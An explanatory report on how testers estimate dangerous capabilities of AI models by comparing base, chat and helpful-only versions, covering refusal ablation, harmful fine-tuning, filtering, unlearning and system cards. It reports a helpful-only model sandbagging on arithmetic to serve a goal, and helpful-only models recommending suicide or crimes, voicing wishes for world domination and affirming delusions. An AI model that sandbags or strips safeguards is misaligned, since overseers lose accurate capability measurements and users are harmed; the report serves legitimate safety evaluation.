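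The same study contains evidence that reasoning training can extend ability. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model on chains of thought written by a stronger one. DeepSeek trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B this way on outputs from its R1 model, and the distilled model consistently beat the base model, even when both were given many attempts. The extra ability came from R1, so a tester could not have found it in the base model.

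Reinforcement learning may also add more than these experiments suggest. Sampling 32 answers per problem during training instead of 8 slightly improved the trained model's results at high k, though the base model still did better. In one group of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed but failed on four that the starting model had solved. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would overtake the base model. They suggest that training in which a model acts repeatedly and learns from the consequences could produce new ways of reasoning. Agents work this way, and testers increasingly worry about what agents can do.

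The recent gains that developers have made through post-training don't settle the dispute, because greater reliability would raise scores too.

### What this means for testing a base model alone

If reasoning training only improves reliability, a tester can use the base model to find out what the finished model can do, but has to give it hundreds of attempts and be able to recognize a correct one. A tester who allowed Qwen2.5-7B one attempt per problem would have reported a score of 10%, even though a few hundred steps of training could raise it to 28%.

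Success is easy to recognize in mathematics, and often in cybersecurity, where a working exploit gets the attacker into the system. In biology, recognizing it may take an expert or a laboratory experiment. A novice with 256 different protocols for growing a pathogen would have little idea which to follow. For that user, the finished model's score on a single attempt is a better guide to the danger than the base model's best result out of 256.

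Reliability also matters more as tasks get longer. In another invented case, a model must get all ten steps of a task right. A base model with a 50% chance at each step completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, while a trained version with a 90% chance at each step completes it 35% of the time. Even with 256 attempts, the base model would have only a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. The base model may already have been able to do every individual step that the trained version can, but a user would reasonably call completing the whole task a new capability.

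If post-training adds abilities that the base model lacks, as distillation did, giving the base model extra attempts won't reveal them. Someone who has the base model's weights and can collect answers from a stronger model may be able to train the base model to be more capable than it was in testing. To estimate how capable it could become, a tester would have to do some post-training too.

### Base models that refuse

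Base models may refuse harmful requests, even though testers usually turn to them to avoid refusals. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful instructions to three small base models: Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They wrote each prompt as a conversation with user and assistant labels, and counted a response as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry".

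On average, the base models refused 48% of the harmful requests and the corresponding chat models refused 90%. Both groups averaged 3% on the harmless requests. The count of base model refusals may be too low, because a base model can refuse in words that the scoring didn't cover.

The researchers then averaged the models' activations for 32 harmful instructions and for 32 harmless ones, and used the difference between the two averages as a "refusal direction". Adding this direction to the base models' activations made them refuse more than 88% of the harmful requests. Removing it from Qwen and Gemma almost eliminated their refusals, even when the direction came from the chat version. In these two families, chat training therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism already in the base model.

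Base models may have learned to refuse from text written by chatbots. Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT, whose refusals had by then spread across the web. But LLaMA 1, whose training data predates ChatGPT, also refused about half the requests. Its refusals were shorter and blunter than its chat version's, and removing the refusal direction didn't stop them. Pythia 12B, another older base model, refused 13% of requests in a follow-up check. People turned down harmful requests in writing long before chatbots existed, so a model could learn the pattern from ordinary text.

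These percentages are rough. Kissane and colleagues caution that they tested only three models and that small edits to a prompt can change a base model's behavior considerably. In the follow-up check, when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, Pythia refused every harmful request, often by claiming not to understand.

A tester can therefore cause refusals by presenting the base model as an assistant, which is also the most natural way to get it to answer questions. Examples in the prompt can lead base models to give harmful answers. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) counts a prompt containing 16 answered questions as a form of attack.

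### Filtering dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Readers of the post by Kissane and colleagues questioned whether Qwen and Gemma were really base models in the usual sense. Google had filtered Gemma 2's pretraining data to remove unsafe text. The training data for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, included text generated by earlier Qwen models and examples of instructions. Both developers still trained their models to predict the next word, but on text that was no longer a plain sample of the internet.

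O'Brien and colleagues tested the limits of such filtering by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens (pieces of text), removing material related to biological threats from the data for some of them. Their filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining documents. In a less strict version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents during the last stage of training and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

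The researchers measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice benchmark about biology that is related to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this benchmark, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model judged each answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models' general knowledge did not appear to decline.

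The group then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of biothreat-related scientific text, which took around 17 hours on two advanced chips. Safeguards that developers add after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of such training, and the filtered models were more than ten times as resistant.

None of these models had instruction or refusal training, so a low biology exam score from a model trained on filtered data would accurately reflect its ability, but that ability would still be limited by a safeguard, the filtering. To learn what the same design could do without any safety measures, a tester would need the unfiltered model, which a developer that filters its data may never train.

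An accurate score for a model can still underestimate what a person could do with it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on scientific abstracts, and the filtered models performed well when they could read the relevant abstract before answering. A model that lacks a fact can use it once a search tool supplies it, so testers should try filtered models with documents and search as well as from memory. The researchers add that someone with such a tool could also use it without the model, which limits how much the model contributes.

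The experiment is also limited because its models were small and less capable than other open models of their size, and its tests used only multiple-choice questions. Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens isn't much in absolute terms, and an attacker who can manage a hundred steps can probably manage thousands. Obtaining good training data may be harder, since creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 and truly dangerous material would take more expertise. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with access to the relevant abstract, all the defenses they tried failed.

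### Adding safety data to pretraining

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge, which a model picks up from a small share of documents, but poorly against tendencies such as a willingness to comply with harmful requests. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* supports their suspicion about tendencies. For this paper, researchers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. They marked harmful text with a special token, rewrote harmful passages to explain the dangers, and turned the worst ones into conversations in which an assistant refuses.

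The researchers varied when this material entered the training. Some models received it from the start and others after 20% or 60% of the tokens, with only safe text until then. A final group was trained on safe text throughout, with none of the safety material. The researchers then tested how often the models produced harmful content, first as base models, then after instruction training, and again after further fine-tuning on school mathematics.

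With ordinary text generation, the base models that received the safety material after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the base model trained only on safe text was the least safe. Earlier studies reported similar results, and one explanation is that a model never trained on harmful content doesn't learn to recognize it. After the mathematics training, which often weakens refusals by accident, introducing the safety material at about 20% worked best. Introducing it from the beginning worked best only when the researchers also used the special token to steer the model away from harmful text during generation.

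The safety material didn't noticeably reduce ability. Average scores on seven standard benchmarks ranged from 35.6% to 37.2%, and the models that received the material from the start scored highest. These models are weak, and larger ones might respond differently. Starting earlier also meant more safety data, so the experiment doesn't fully separate timing from quantity. The researchers note that more data did not consistently make the models safer, which suggests that timing had some effect of its own.

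Pretraining measures can lower a base model's score on a dangerous task by withholding knowledge or by teaching the model to refuse. To help tell which happened, a tester could fine-tune a copy of the model only to comply with requests. This should raise the score much more if the model was refusing than if it lacked the knowledge.

Outsiders will find it hard to know which to expect. O'Brien and colleagues noted in August 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but none had said precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked that the filter worked.

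## Experiments that remove the safeguards of open-weight models

A base model differs from its chat version in skill as well as in refusals, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards. Open weights allow a cleaner comparison, because a tester can remove the chat model's refusals and put the same questions to the original and the altered copy. Members of the public can make the same change. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Many users lack the skill or the motive to do this themselves, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes, but highly motivated attackers may have the skill.

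### How the Safety Gap Toolkit works

FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, released the Safety Gap Toolkit as open-source software in July 2025. The toolkit removes an open-weight chat model's refusals and tests the model before and after. An ideal test would put realistic dangerous questions to both versions and check their answers against those of experts. The researchers knew of no such benchmark and thought that publishing one could be a security risk, so they measured knowledge and compliance on separate sets of questions, and answer quality on a third.

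The knowledge questions come from the full WMDP benchmark, which has nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The toolkit compares the probabilities that the model assigns to A, B, C and D as its first token and takes the most likely letter as the answer. It gets an answer this way even when the model would have refused to write one, so refusals don't lower the score.

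To measure compliance, FAR.AI had a language model write harmful requests and used a safety classifier to discard any that seemed harmless. That left 283 requests about biological weapons, 312 about chemical weapons and 516 about cyberattacks. Another model judges whether each response complies. The dataset has no answer key, so a response can count as compliant even if it is wrong.

The quality test consists of 100 harmless trivia questions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku rates the answers. It is meant to catch damage that multiple-choice questions might miss.

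The toolkit combines the first two measures:

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × compliance rate

The safety gap is this figure after the safeguards are removed minus the figure before. A model that gets 80% of the knowledge questions right and complies with 10% of harmful requests scores 0.08. If removing its refusals raises compliance to 90% and doesn't change its knowledge, it scores 0.72, and the gap is 0.64. The calculation doesn't account for answer quality.

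FAR.AI removed refusals in two ways. It fine-tuned models on 51 harmful requests paired with compliant answers, and it used refusal ablation, which requires no training. Ablation finds a direction in the model's activations associated with refusing and edits the weights to suppress it. This direction is much like the one Kissane and colleagues found in base models.

### Results by model size

FAR.AI tested Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 chat models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. These are the biology results before and after fine-tuning on the 51 harmful examples:

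| Chat model | Accuracy, before and after | Compliance, before and after | Effective dangerous capability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 57%, 57% | 2%, 58% | 0.01, 0.33 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 66%, 67% | 3%, 70% | 0.02, 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 73%, 73% | 0%, 73% | 0.00, 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 82%, 82% | 18%, 78% | 0.15, 0.64 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | 85%, 85% | 3%, 80% | 0.03, 0.68 |
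| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 51%, 45% | 74%, 51% | 0.38, 0.23 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 67%, 67% | 75%, 79% | 0.50, 0.53 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 75%, 75% | 43%, 98% | 0.32, 0.74 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 81%, 82% | 20%, 95% | 0.16, 0.78 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 84%, 84% | 21%, 92% | 0.18, 0.77 |

Accuracy barely changed in all but the smallest model. Refusal training seems to have hidden these models' knowledge without erasing it, which is an assumption of the argument for worst-case testing.

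In the Qwen family, the original 1.5B model looked the most dangerous of the five and the original 32B model the least. After fine-tuning, the 32B model scored highest, so testing only the originals would have been badly misleading.

A removal method can make a model worse, as happened with the smallest Qwen model. It already complied with about three-quarters of harmful requests, so it had few refusals to remove, and fine-tuning lowered both its accuracy and its compliance. Ablation failed because the researchers couldn't find a suitable direction to suppress.

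### Why the gap widens with scale

When removing the safeguards leaves a model's accuracy unchanged, the safety gap equals that accuracy multiplied by the increase in compliance. If two models refuse equally often, the more accurate one has the wider gap, because it is more likely to answer a refused question correctly once its safeguards are removed.

The gap was 0.32 for the smallest Llama model and 0.65 for the largest. Fine-tuning raised compliance by 56 points in the smallest model and 77 points in the largest. If the largest model's compliance had also risen by only 56 points, its greater knowledge would have given it a gap of 0.48. Knowledge therefore explains roughly half the widening in this family, and the larger rise in compliance explains the rest.

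In the Qwen family, the gap between scores before and after safeguard removal grows with model size almost entirely because the larger models refuse more often. The two smallest models refused only about a quarter of harmful requests, while the two largest refused about four-fifths. Stronger refusal training widens the gap by lowering the score before removal, so a wide gap can mean that a developer's safeguards work well until someone removes them. A narrow gap is also ambiguous, because the model may know nothing dangerous or may never have refused.

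Llama-3.3 70B is one exception to the trend. Its gap was 0.49, slightly narrower than the 8B model's, because the original 70B model complied more often. The Llama models come from three releases, so they differ in more than size. The score after removal is more informative about the risk of an open-weight release than the gap is, and it rose with each increase in model size in the Llama family.

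Guessing inflates the scores of the small models. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer gets 46% on WMDP-Bio. That is only 11 points below the 1B model's score but 39 points below the 405B model's. Knowledge probably grows faster with model size than the effective scores do.

### What the toolkit leaves out

The score after removal depends on how the tester removed the refusals. Ablation raised the Llama 8B model's compliance to 98%, which would give it an effective score of 0.73. Fine-tuning raised compliance to 73%, which would give it a score of 0.53. Fine-tuning also lowered the quality of the model's trivia answers from 93% to 70%, while ablation left it almost unchanged. This drop did not appear in the multiple-choice score, and it was smaller in the 405B model, at 5 points.

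Even fine-tuning on harmless data removed many refusals. After training on 1,000 examples with only safe answers, many of them explicit refusals, the 405B model complied with 77% of the biological requests. A company that adapts an open-weight model for an ordinary purpose could therefore accidentally weaken the model's safeguards and pass that model on to its users.

*A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) covers only two model families, both with ordinary refusal training, so it can't show how wide the safety gap would be for models designed to resist tampering. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues add that the toolkit offers only two methods for removing safeguards, has small datasets and might need changes to work on base models. It also doesn't train models in dangerous subjects or give them tools. An attacker who did either could get more out of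 a model than these scores indicate.

### Recovering knowledge that a model has supposedly unlearned

Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, which is called unlearning. If unlearning worked, removing the model's refusals would expose none of that knowledge. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the knowledge was gone.

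The researchers applied eight unlearning methods to one chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to suppress its knowledge of hazardous biology. They saved versions at several stages and added one that other researchers had published, for a total of 65 models. They then tried to recover the knowledge with 11 attacks. Five changed only the prompt, and the other six tampered with the model's activations or weights, in some cases through fine-tuning.

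The best version from each of four methods illustrates the range of results:

| Version | WMDP-Bio accuracy, no attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Quality of long answers (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 |
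| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 |

After Representation Rerouting, accuracy was close to the 25% expected from guessing. The best prompt raised it by only two points, but tampering recovered nearly all of the lost accuracy. A tester limited to prompts would have concluded that the method had worked.

The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised accuracy by more than 25 points. So little training is unlikely to have taught the model the subject again, which suggests that most of the knowledge had never been removed. Tamper Attack Resistance resisted the attacks better, but it damaged the model so badly that it often had trouble producing fluent text. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning without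 such damage.

Che and colleagues also asked whether tampering could predict how well a model would withstand prompt attacks that the tester hadn't tried. This bears on the assumption that no user of a chat model will get more from it than a tester who can change the model. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK government's AI Security Institute contributed another prompt attack, which it had kept secret from the researchers defending the models. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65.

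These results generally support the assumption, with exceptions. On the original chat model, for example, a prompt attack reached 75%, while the best tampering attack reached 71%. A tester with access to the weights should therefore also try prompt attacks and report the highest result.

Tampering was less useful for predicting exactly how well prompt attacks would do. In one comparison of statistical models with four predictors, the correlation with the worst prompt attack rose from 0.77 to 0.83 when the predictors included tampering results. Che and colleagues repeated the experiment with nine models, eight trained to resist jailbreaks and one to comply with harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompt attacks, but nine models were too few to show a reliable correlation. All the models in both experiments derive from the same 8-billion-parameter model, so larger or more recent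 ones might behave differently.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

FAR.AI's fine-tuning taught models to comply, but it wasn't designed to make them better at biology or hacking. A capable attacker might want a model that complies and is also more skilled in those areas. OpenAI examined this possibility before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model, in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call OpenAI's method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*.

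The researchers did more than remove the model's refusals for two reasons. Sophisticated attackers might deliberately train the model to cause harm, and a company that fine-tuned it for ordinary science or security work might unintentionally strengthen the same abilities. The researchers assumed an attacker who understood machine learning, could collect specialist data, and could spend millions of dollars on computing, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

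OpenAI made a helpful-only version that refused almost no unsafe prompts and kept its scores on general benchmarks. It also trained one version to do as well as possible in biology, using a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, using capture-the-flag exercises. The researchers left out AI self-improvement, the third category in OpenAI's safety framework, because they thought the model was far from a dangerous level and that a little more training wouldn't change that.

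For comparison, the researchers used three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, without fine-tuning them, and got around their refusals with jailbreaks and repeated sampling. They also used OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology they used a helpful-only version, and for cybersecurity the ordinary version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

#### Biology

The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long-answer questions about creating biological threats because it refused them all. After malicious fine-tuning, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had trained it specifically for that task.

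The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that papers tend to leave out, but did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other three biology tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on risks from biotechnology, helped run four more tests. On average across those four, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

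Some of the gains came from removing refusals and some from greater ability, much of which came from the browser. A tester who only removed the refusals would have underestimated what the model could do with a search tool.

#### Cybersecurity

Here, malicious fine-tuning made little difference. The model's score on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On harder exercises that simulate a network, every model scored zero unless it received hints.

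The original gpt-oss never refused these exercises, so OpenAI had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, clumsy use of tools and giving up on promising approaches. The browser helped the model make progress only 4% of the time. Other elicitation methods, including training on another model's successful solutions, added at most four points. Repeated attempts might have helped more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts may be practical for an attacker searching public code for vulnerabilities, but would be risky for one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

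#### The release decision

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold in both subjects. Since the fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally weaker than o3, the results suggested it was below the threshold too. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model also scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss, so its release would add little to what attackers already had. Wallace and colleagues say these findings contributed to the decision to release the model, though OpenAI also considered other evidence.

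The comparison with other open-weight models was, if anything, unfavorable to gpt-oss, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune the others and so probably underestimated their capabilities. The argument depends more on the comparison with o3, which is harder for outsiders to check because it relies on OpenAI's judgment that o3 was below "High".

METR (2025), an organization that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and pointed out a weakness. On OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, o3 had beaten the expert baseline on all but ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in protocols. The verdict therefore depended especially on that test. METR asked OpenAI to check ProtocolQA's reliability and to train gpt-oss on more similar material. OpenAI did both and found that an earlier version of the test had overestimated performance. Wallace and colleagues also introduced a new troubleshooting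 test, on which o3 again scored below the expert threshold.

METR also asked for clear criteria for "High" capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't disclose them or its reasoning. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR considered five of its six most urgent ones fully implemented. METR could suggest only measures that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, and it didn't assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. It worked under a nondisclosure agreement and removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, though it says its conclusions didn't change.

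Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have underestimated what the model could be made to do. Their training data was limited and contained no real, previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and their scaffolding was simple. They had also filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data, and an attacker might gain something by putting it back. Their estimate therefore applies to the attacker they described and the tools of 2025. Like GovAI, they warn that small increases in risk could add up over a series of releases.

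#### Similar tests of later models

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls such tests a necessary step and proposes also testing other changes, such as merging a model with another or removing parts of it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), there is still no settled way to do this rigorously. Casper and colleagues note that even fine-tuning attacks can vary in data, length and settings, so testing every combination would cost too much.

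### Whether a helpful-only model is a faithful copy

These experiments use the altered model to estimate what an attacker could get from the original. The estimate is best if removing refusals changes nothing else. Sometimes it does change other things, as in FAR.AI's experiments, where fine-tuning also lowered the quality of harmless answers. This kind of damage is avoidable, since OpenAI's helpful-only gpt-oss kept its benchmark scores after OpenAI adjusted the training.

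Changes in character are harder to detect with benchmarks. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a helpful-only GPT-4o, which OpenAI used for internal evaluations, sometimes recommended suicide to users who hadn't raised the subject. The researchers thought the helpful-only training had probably caused this.

In 2026, researchers in MATS and the Anthropic Fellows Program, two training programs for AI safety research, looked for such side effects more systematically. They tested helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, Jinx-32B (an existing helpful-only model made from Qwen3-32B), and a Qwen3.5 model with its refusals ablated.

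Helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often declined harmful requests, and helpful-only Opus 4.5 occasionally did. These refusals would lower their scores on a dangerous-capability test.

Helpful-only Opus 4.5 also sandbagged more than the ordinary version in one experiment. The researchers gave the models arithmetic problems, a goal, and information suggesting that a high score would interfere with the goal. The ordinary model often recognized the situation as a test and rejected the premise, while the helpful-only model more often put the goal ahead of accuracy. The effect on capability scores may be small, because capability tests don't normally include an incentive to score low. Still, testers can't assume that a model without refusals will always perform as well as it can.

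The censorship results show another way in which an answer can differ from a model's best answer. Qwen's developer trained its models not to discuss subjects that the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. The researchers counted an answer as censored if the model refused or adopted the party's framing:

| Model | Censored, with reasoning | Censored, without reasoning | Party framing, with reasoning | Party framing, without reasoning |
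|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, original | 93.5% | 99.5% | 72.5% | 79.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, refusals ablated | 96.5% | 91.5% | 96.5% | 91.5% |
| Jinx-32B | 55.0% | 67.0% | 50.0% | 61.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, helpful-only | 6.7% | 5.0% | 6.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, helpful-only | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, helpful-only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With reasoning on, the original Qwen3.5 refused 21% of the questions and gave slanted answers to most of the rest. Ablation removed the refusals, but the model then gave slanted answers to nearly all the questions. The small differences among the Claude models may be due to chance. The table has no results for Qwen3-32B, the model Jinx-32B came from, so we can't tell how much Jinx-32B's training changed its answers.

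The same thing could happen with dangerous subjects if a developer trained a model to give wrong answers about them instead of refusing. Casper and colleagues describe research into teaching models false beliefs about hazardous procedures. Removing such a model's refusals might leave those beliefs in place, and testers would then interpret its wrong answers as a lack of knowledge.

Other side effects concern the model's behavior. Jinx-32B sometimes recommended crimes or expressed a wish for world domination. Most of the models affirmed users' delusions, and some expressed regret after giving harmful answers. A tendency to agree with users could also affect a capability test. For instance, a model helping a novice with an experiment might accept the novice's mistaken explanation of what went wrong.

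To find the cause, the researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to comply with harmful requests, and many of the same problems appeared. Fine-tuning on a similar amount of harmless data didn't cause serious misalignment or much harmful compliance, so the compliance training seems to have caused the problems. However, FAR.AI had found that harmless training could remove many refusals, which suggests that the effect of harmless training depends on the model and the data.

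The researchers reduced most of the problems by also training the models on a written description of a coherent helpful-only character. The models still affirmed delusions, and those also trained on synthetic documents about the character sandbagged more than the others. Helpful-only versions that comply with nearly every request can therefore still differ considerably depending on how a developer makes them.

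For capability tests, some of these differences are easy to check. A tester can measure how often the helpful-only version still refuses and compare its scores on harmless tasks with the chat model's. METR asked OpenAI for refusal rates before and after fine-tuning and for a breakdown of which failures were refusals. But helpful-only training can also change a model's tendencies, such as whether it deceives users or seeks power, so testers need to examine those in the version that people will use.

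## Developers' tests of their own models with and without safeguards

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals and compare the result with the original. For a closed model, usually only the developer can make a helpful-only version, so outsiders depend on what the developer reports. Developers publish most of these results in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards. To estimate a safety gap from a system card, a reader needs to know which version the developer tested and how the released product performed on the same test.

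### Which version takes the tests

Anthropic releases its strongest model in two configurations, Fable for general use and Mythos for approved organizations. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" and reflecting the model's underlying capabilities. It describes a separate helpful-only version in almost the same words.

Refusals by Mythos 5.1 tended to lower results in the expert red teaming, the trials with people and some of the automated biology tests, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, a copy of the model saved partway through training. Mythos 5.1 therefore seems to keep at least some of its refusal training, which would make it closer to a chat model with its outer safeguards off than to a helpful-only model. In the summary of its findings, Anthropic doesn't mention the earlier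 snapshot and states that all the evaluations used the final snapshot of Mythos 5.1, which is wrong for several of the biology results.

The helpful-only snapshot also refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks. Anthropic doesn't think this affected its conclusions, and it considers the snapshot representative of the final model. But if later training made the model better at biology, the helpful-only results would be somewhat too low.

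Anthropic chose which version of the model to test based on which of two thresholds the test concerned. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use known chemical or biological weapons. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-resourced team would need to develop new ones. The automated CB-1 tests include planning how to acquire a pathogen, which a model is likely to refuse. For CB-2, Anthropic gave the final version of Mythos 5.1 tasks such as designing RNA sequences and predicting whether altered virus shells would still package genetic material. These tasks resemble ordinary research, so refusals are presumably less of a problem.

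Anthropic may also use different versions of a model within a single card to measure different things. For its September 2026 card on Claude Opus 5.5, it tested how well a helpful-only variant with reduced safety training could run a simulated covert influence campaign. The variant did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Mythos 5.1. In separate tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent, Anthropic left out the additional safeguards it applies in production, and the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. That result reflects the model's own refusal training. A customer's malicious request would also have to get past the production safeguards.

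The newest pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that they are the same underlying model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Mythos 5.2's results on CVE Rediscovery, Anthropic's test of whether a model can find 1,829 already published software vulnerabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), gives a Mythos 5.2 result from ExploitGym, a set of exercises, some unsolvable, in exploiting software flaws. Neither account includes a matching score for Fable 5.2. The table adds OpenAI's test of gpt-oss-120b for comparison, because OpenAI reported that model's results both with and without refusals.

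| Model | Test | Version tested | Result | Result with safeguards on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Expert red teaming in biology | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Median uplift rating of 2 out of 4 | None beside it |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Expert red teaming in chemistry | Earlier helpful-only snapshot | Two experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable expert; a third rated it 0 | None beside it |
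| Claude Opus 5.5 | CVE Rediscovery | Safeguards disabled | 81.3% | None in Help Net Security's account |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | CVE Rediscovery | Mythos configuration | 89.6% | None in Help Net Security's account |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | ExploitGym | Mythos configuration | 341 of 869 exercises | None in Mowshowitz's account |
| gpt-oss-120b | Long-answer questions on biological threats | Trained for biology, without refusals | Above the approximate expert baseline of 20% | 0%, because it refused every question |

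The two CVE Rediscovery scores differ by about 150 vulnerabilities. Disabling Opus 5.5's safeguards makes the comparison fairer, since its classifiers could otherwise have blocked work that Mythos 5.2 was allowed to do. The phrase "safeguards disabled" doesn't make clear whether Opus 5.5 kept its refusal training. The vulnerabilities were also public, so some may have been in both models' training data.

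A with-safeguards score for Fable 5.2 would be harder to interpret than one for a model that simply refuses, because an older model answers the requests that Fable's classifiers block. Opus 4.8 answers those about cybersecurity, and Opus 5 answers those about biology. Suppose Fable solved 36 of 100 cybersecurity tasks itself, the classifiers blocked 60, and Opus 4.8 solved 24 of those. The product would score 60%, but two-fifths of its successes would have come from the older model. A developer that publishes such a score should also publish how many requests the classifiers blocked and how the fallback model did on them.

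Anthropic reports that in early testing across its products, Fable 5.2's safeguards produced about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1's, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. It says the safeguards are as robust as before. Most people who use these products aren't attackers, so the drop mainly suggests that the classifiers interfere less with legitimate work. Testers have to try to get past the classifiers to learn whether they still stop attackers.

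### How Anthropic interprets its results

In the expert red teaming of Mythos 5.1, specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defense used the model to develop catastrophic scenarios. They rated its uplift from 0, for nothing beyond textbooks and simple web searches, to 4, for rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in their knowledge of neighboring fields. No expert has yet given any model a 4. Ratings in chemistry varied, with one expert giving the model a 0, which shows how much such ratings depend on the person using the model.

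Anthropic also had five teams spend 16 hours planning how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Each team paired a PhD biologist with a specialist in language models. Two of the biologists were plant pathologists and the other three were microbiologists. The graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, although the plant pathologists' teams scored slightly higher overall. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team worked without it, so the test didn't measure uplift.

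These exercises exposed weaknesses in the model's judgment. It offered optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it, and some of its figures for yields and doses turned out to be guesses. Anthropic notes that these problems may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version. If so, that version is a slightly worse assistant than the final model would be without refusals, and tests of it could underestimate what users could get from the final model by bypassing its refusals.

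Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, partly as a precaution, so it gives the model the corresponding protections. It concluded that the model doesn't reach CB-2, citing weak new ideas, poor strategic judgment and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Opus 5.5.

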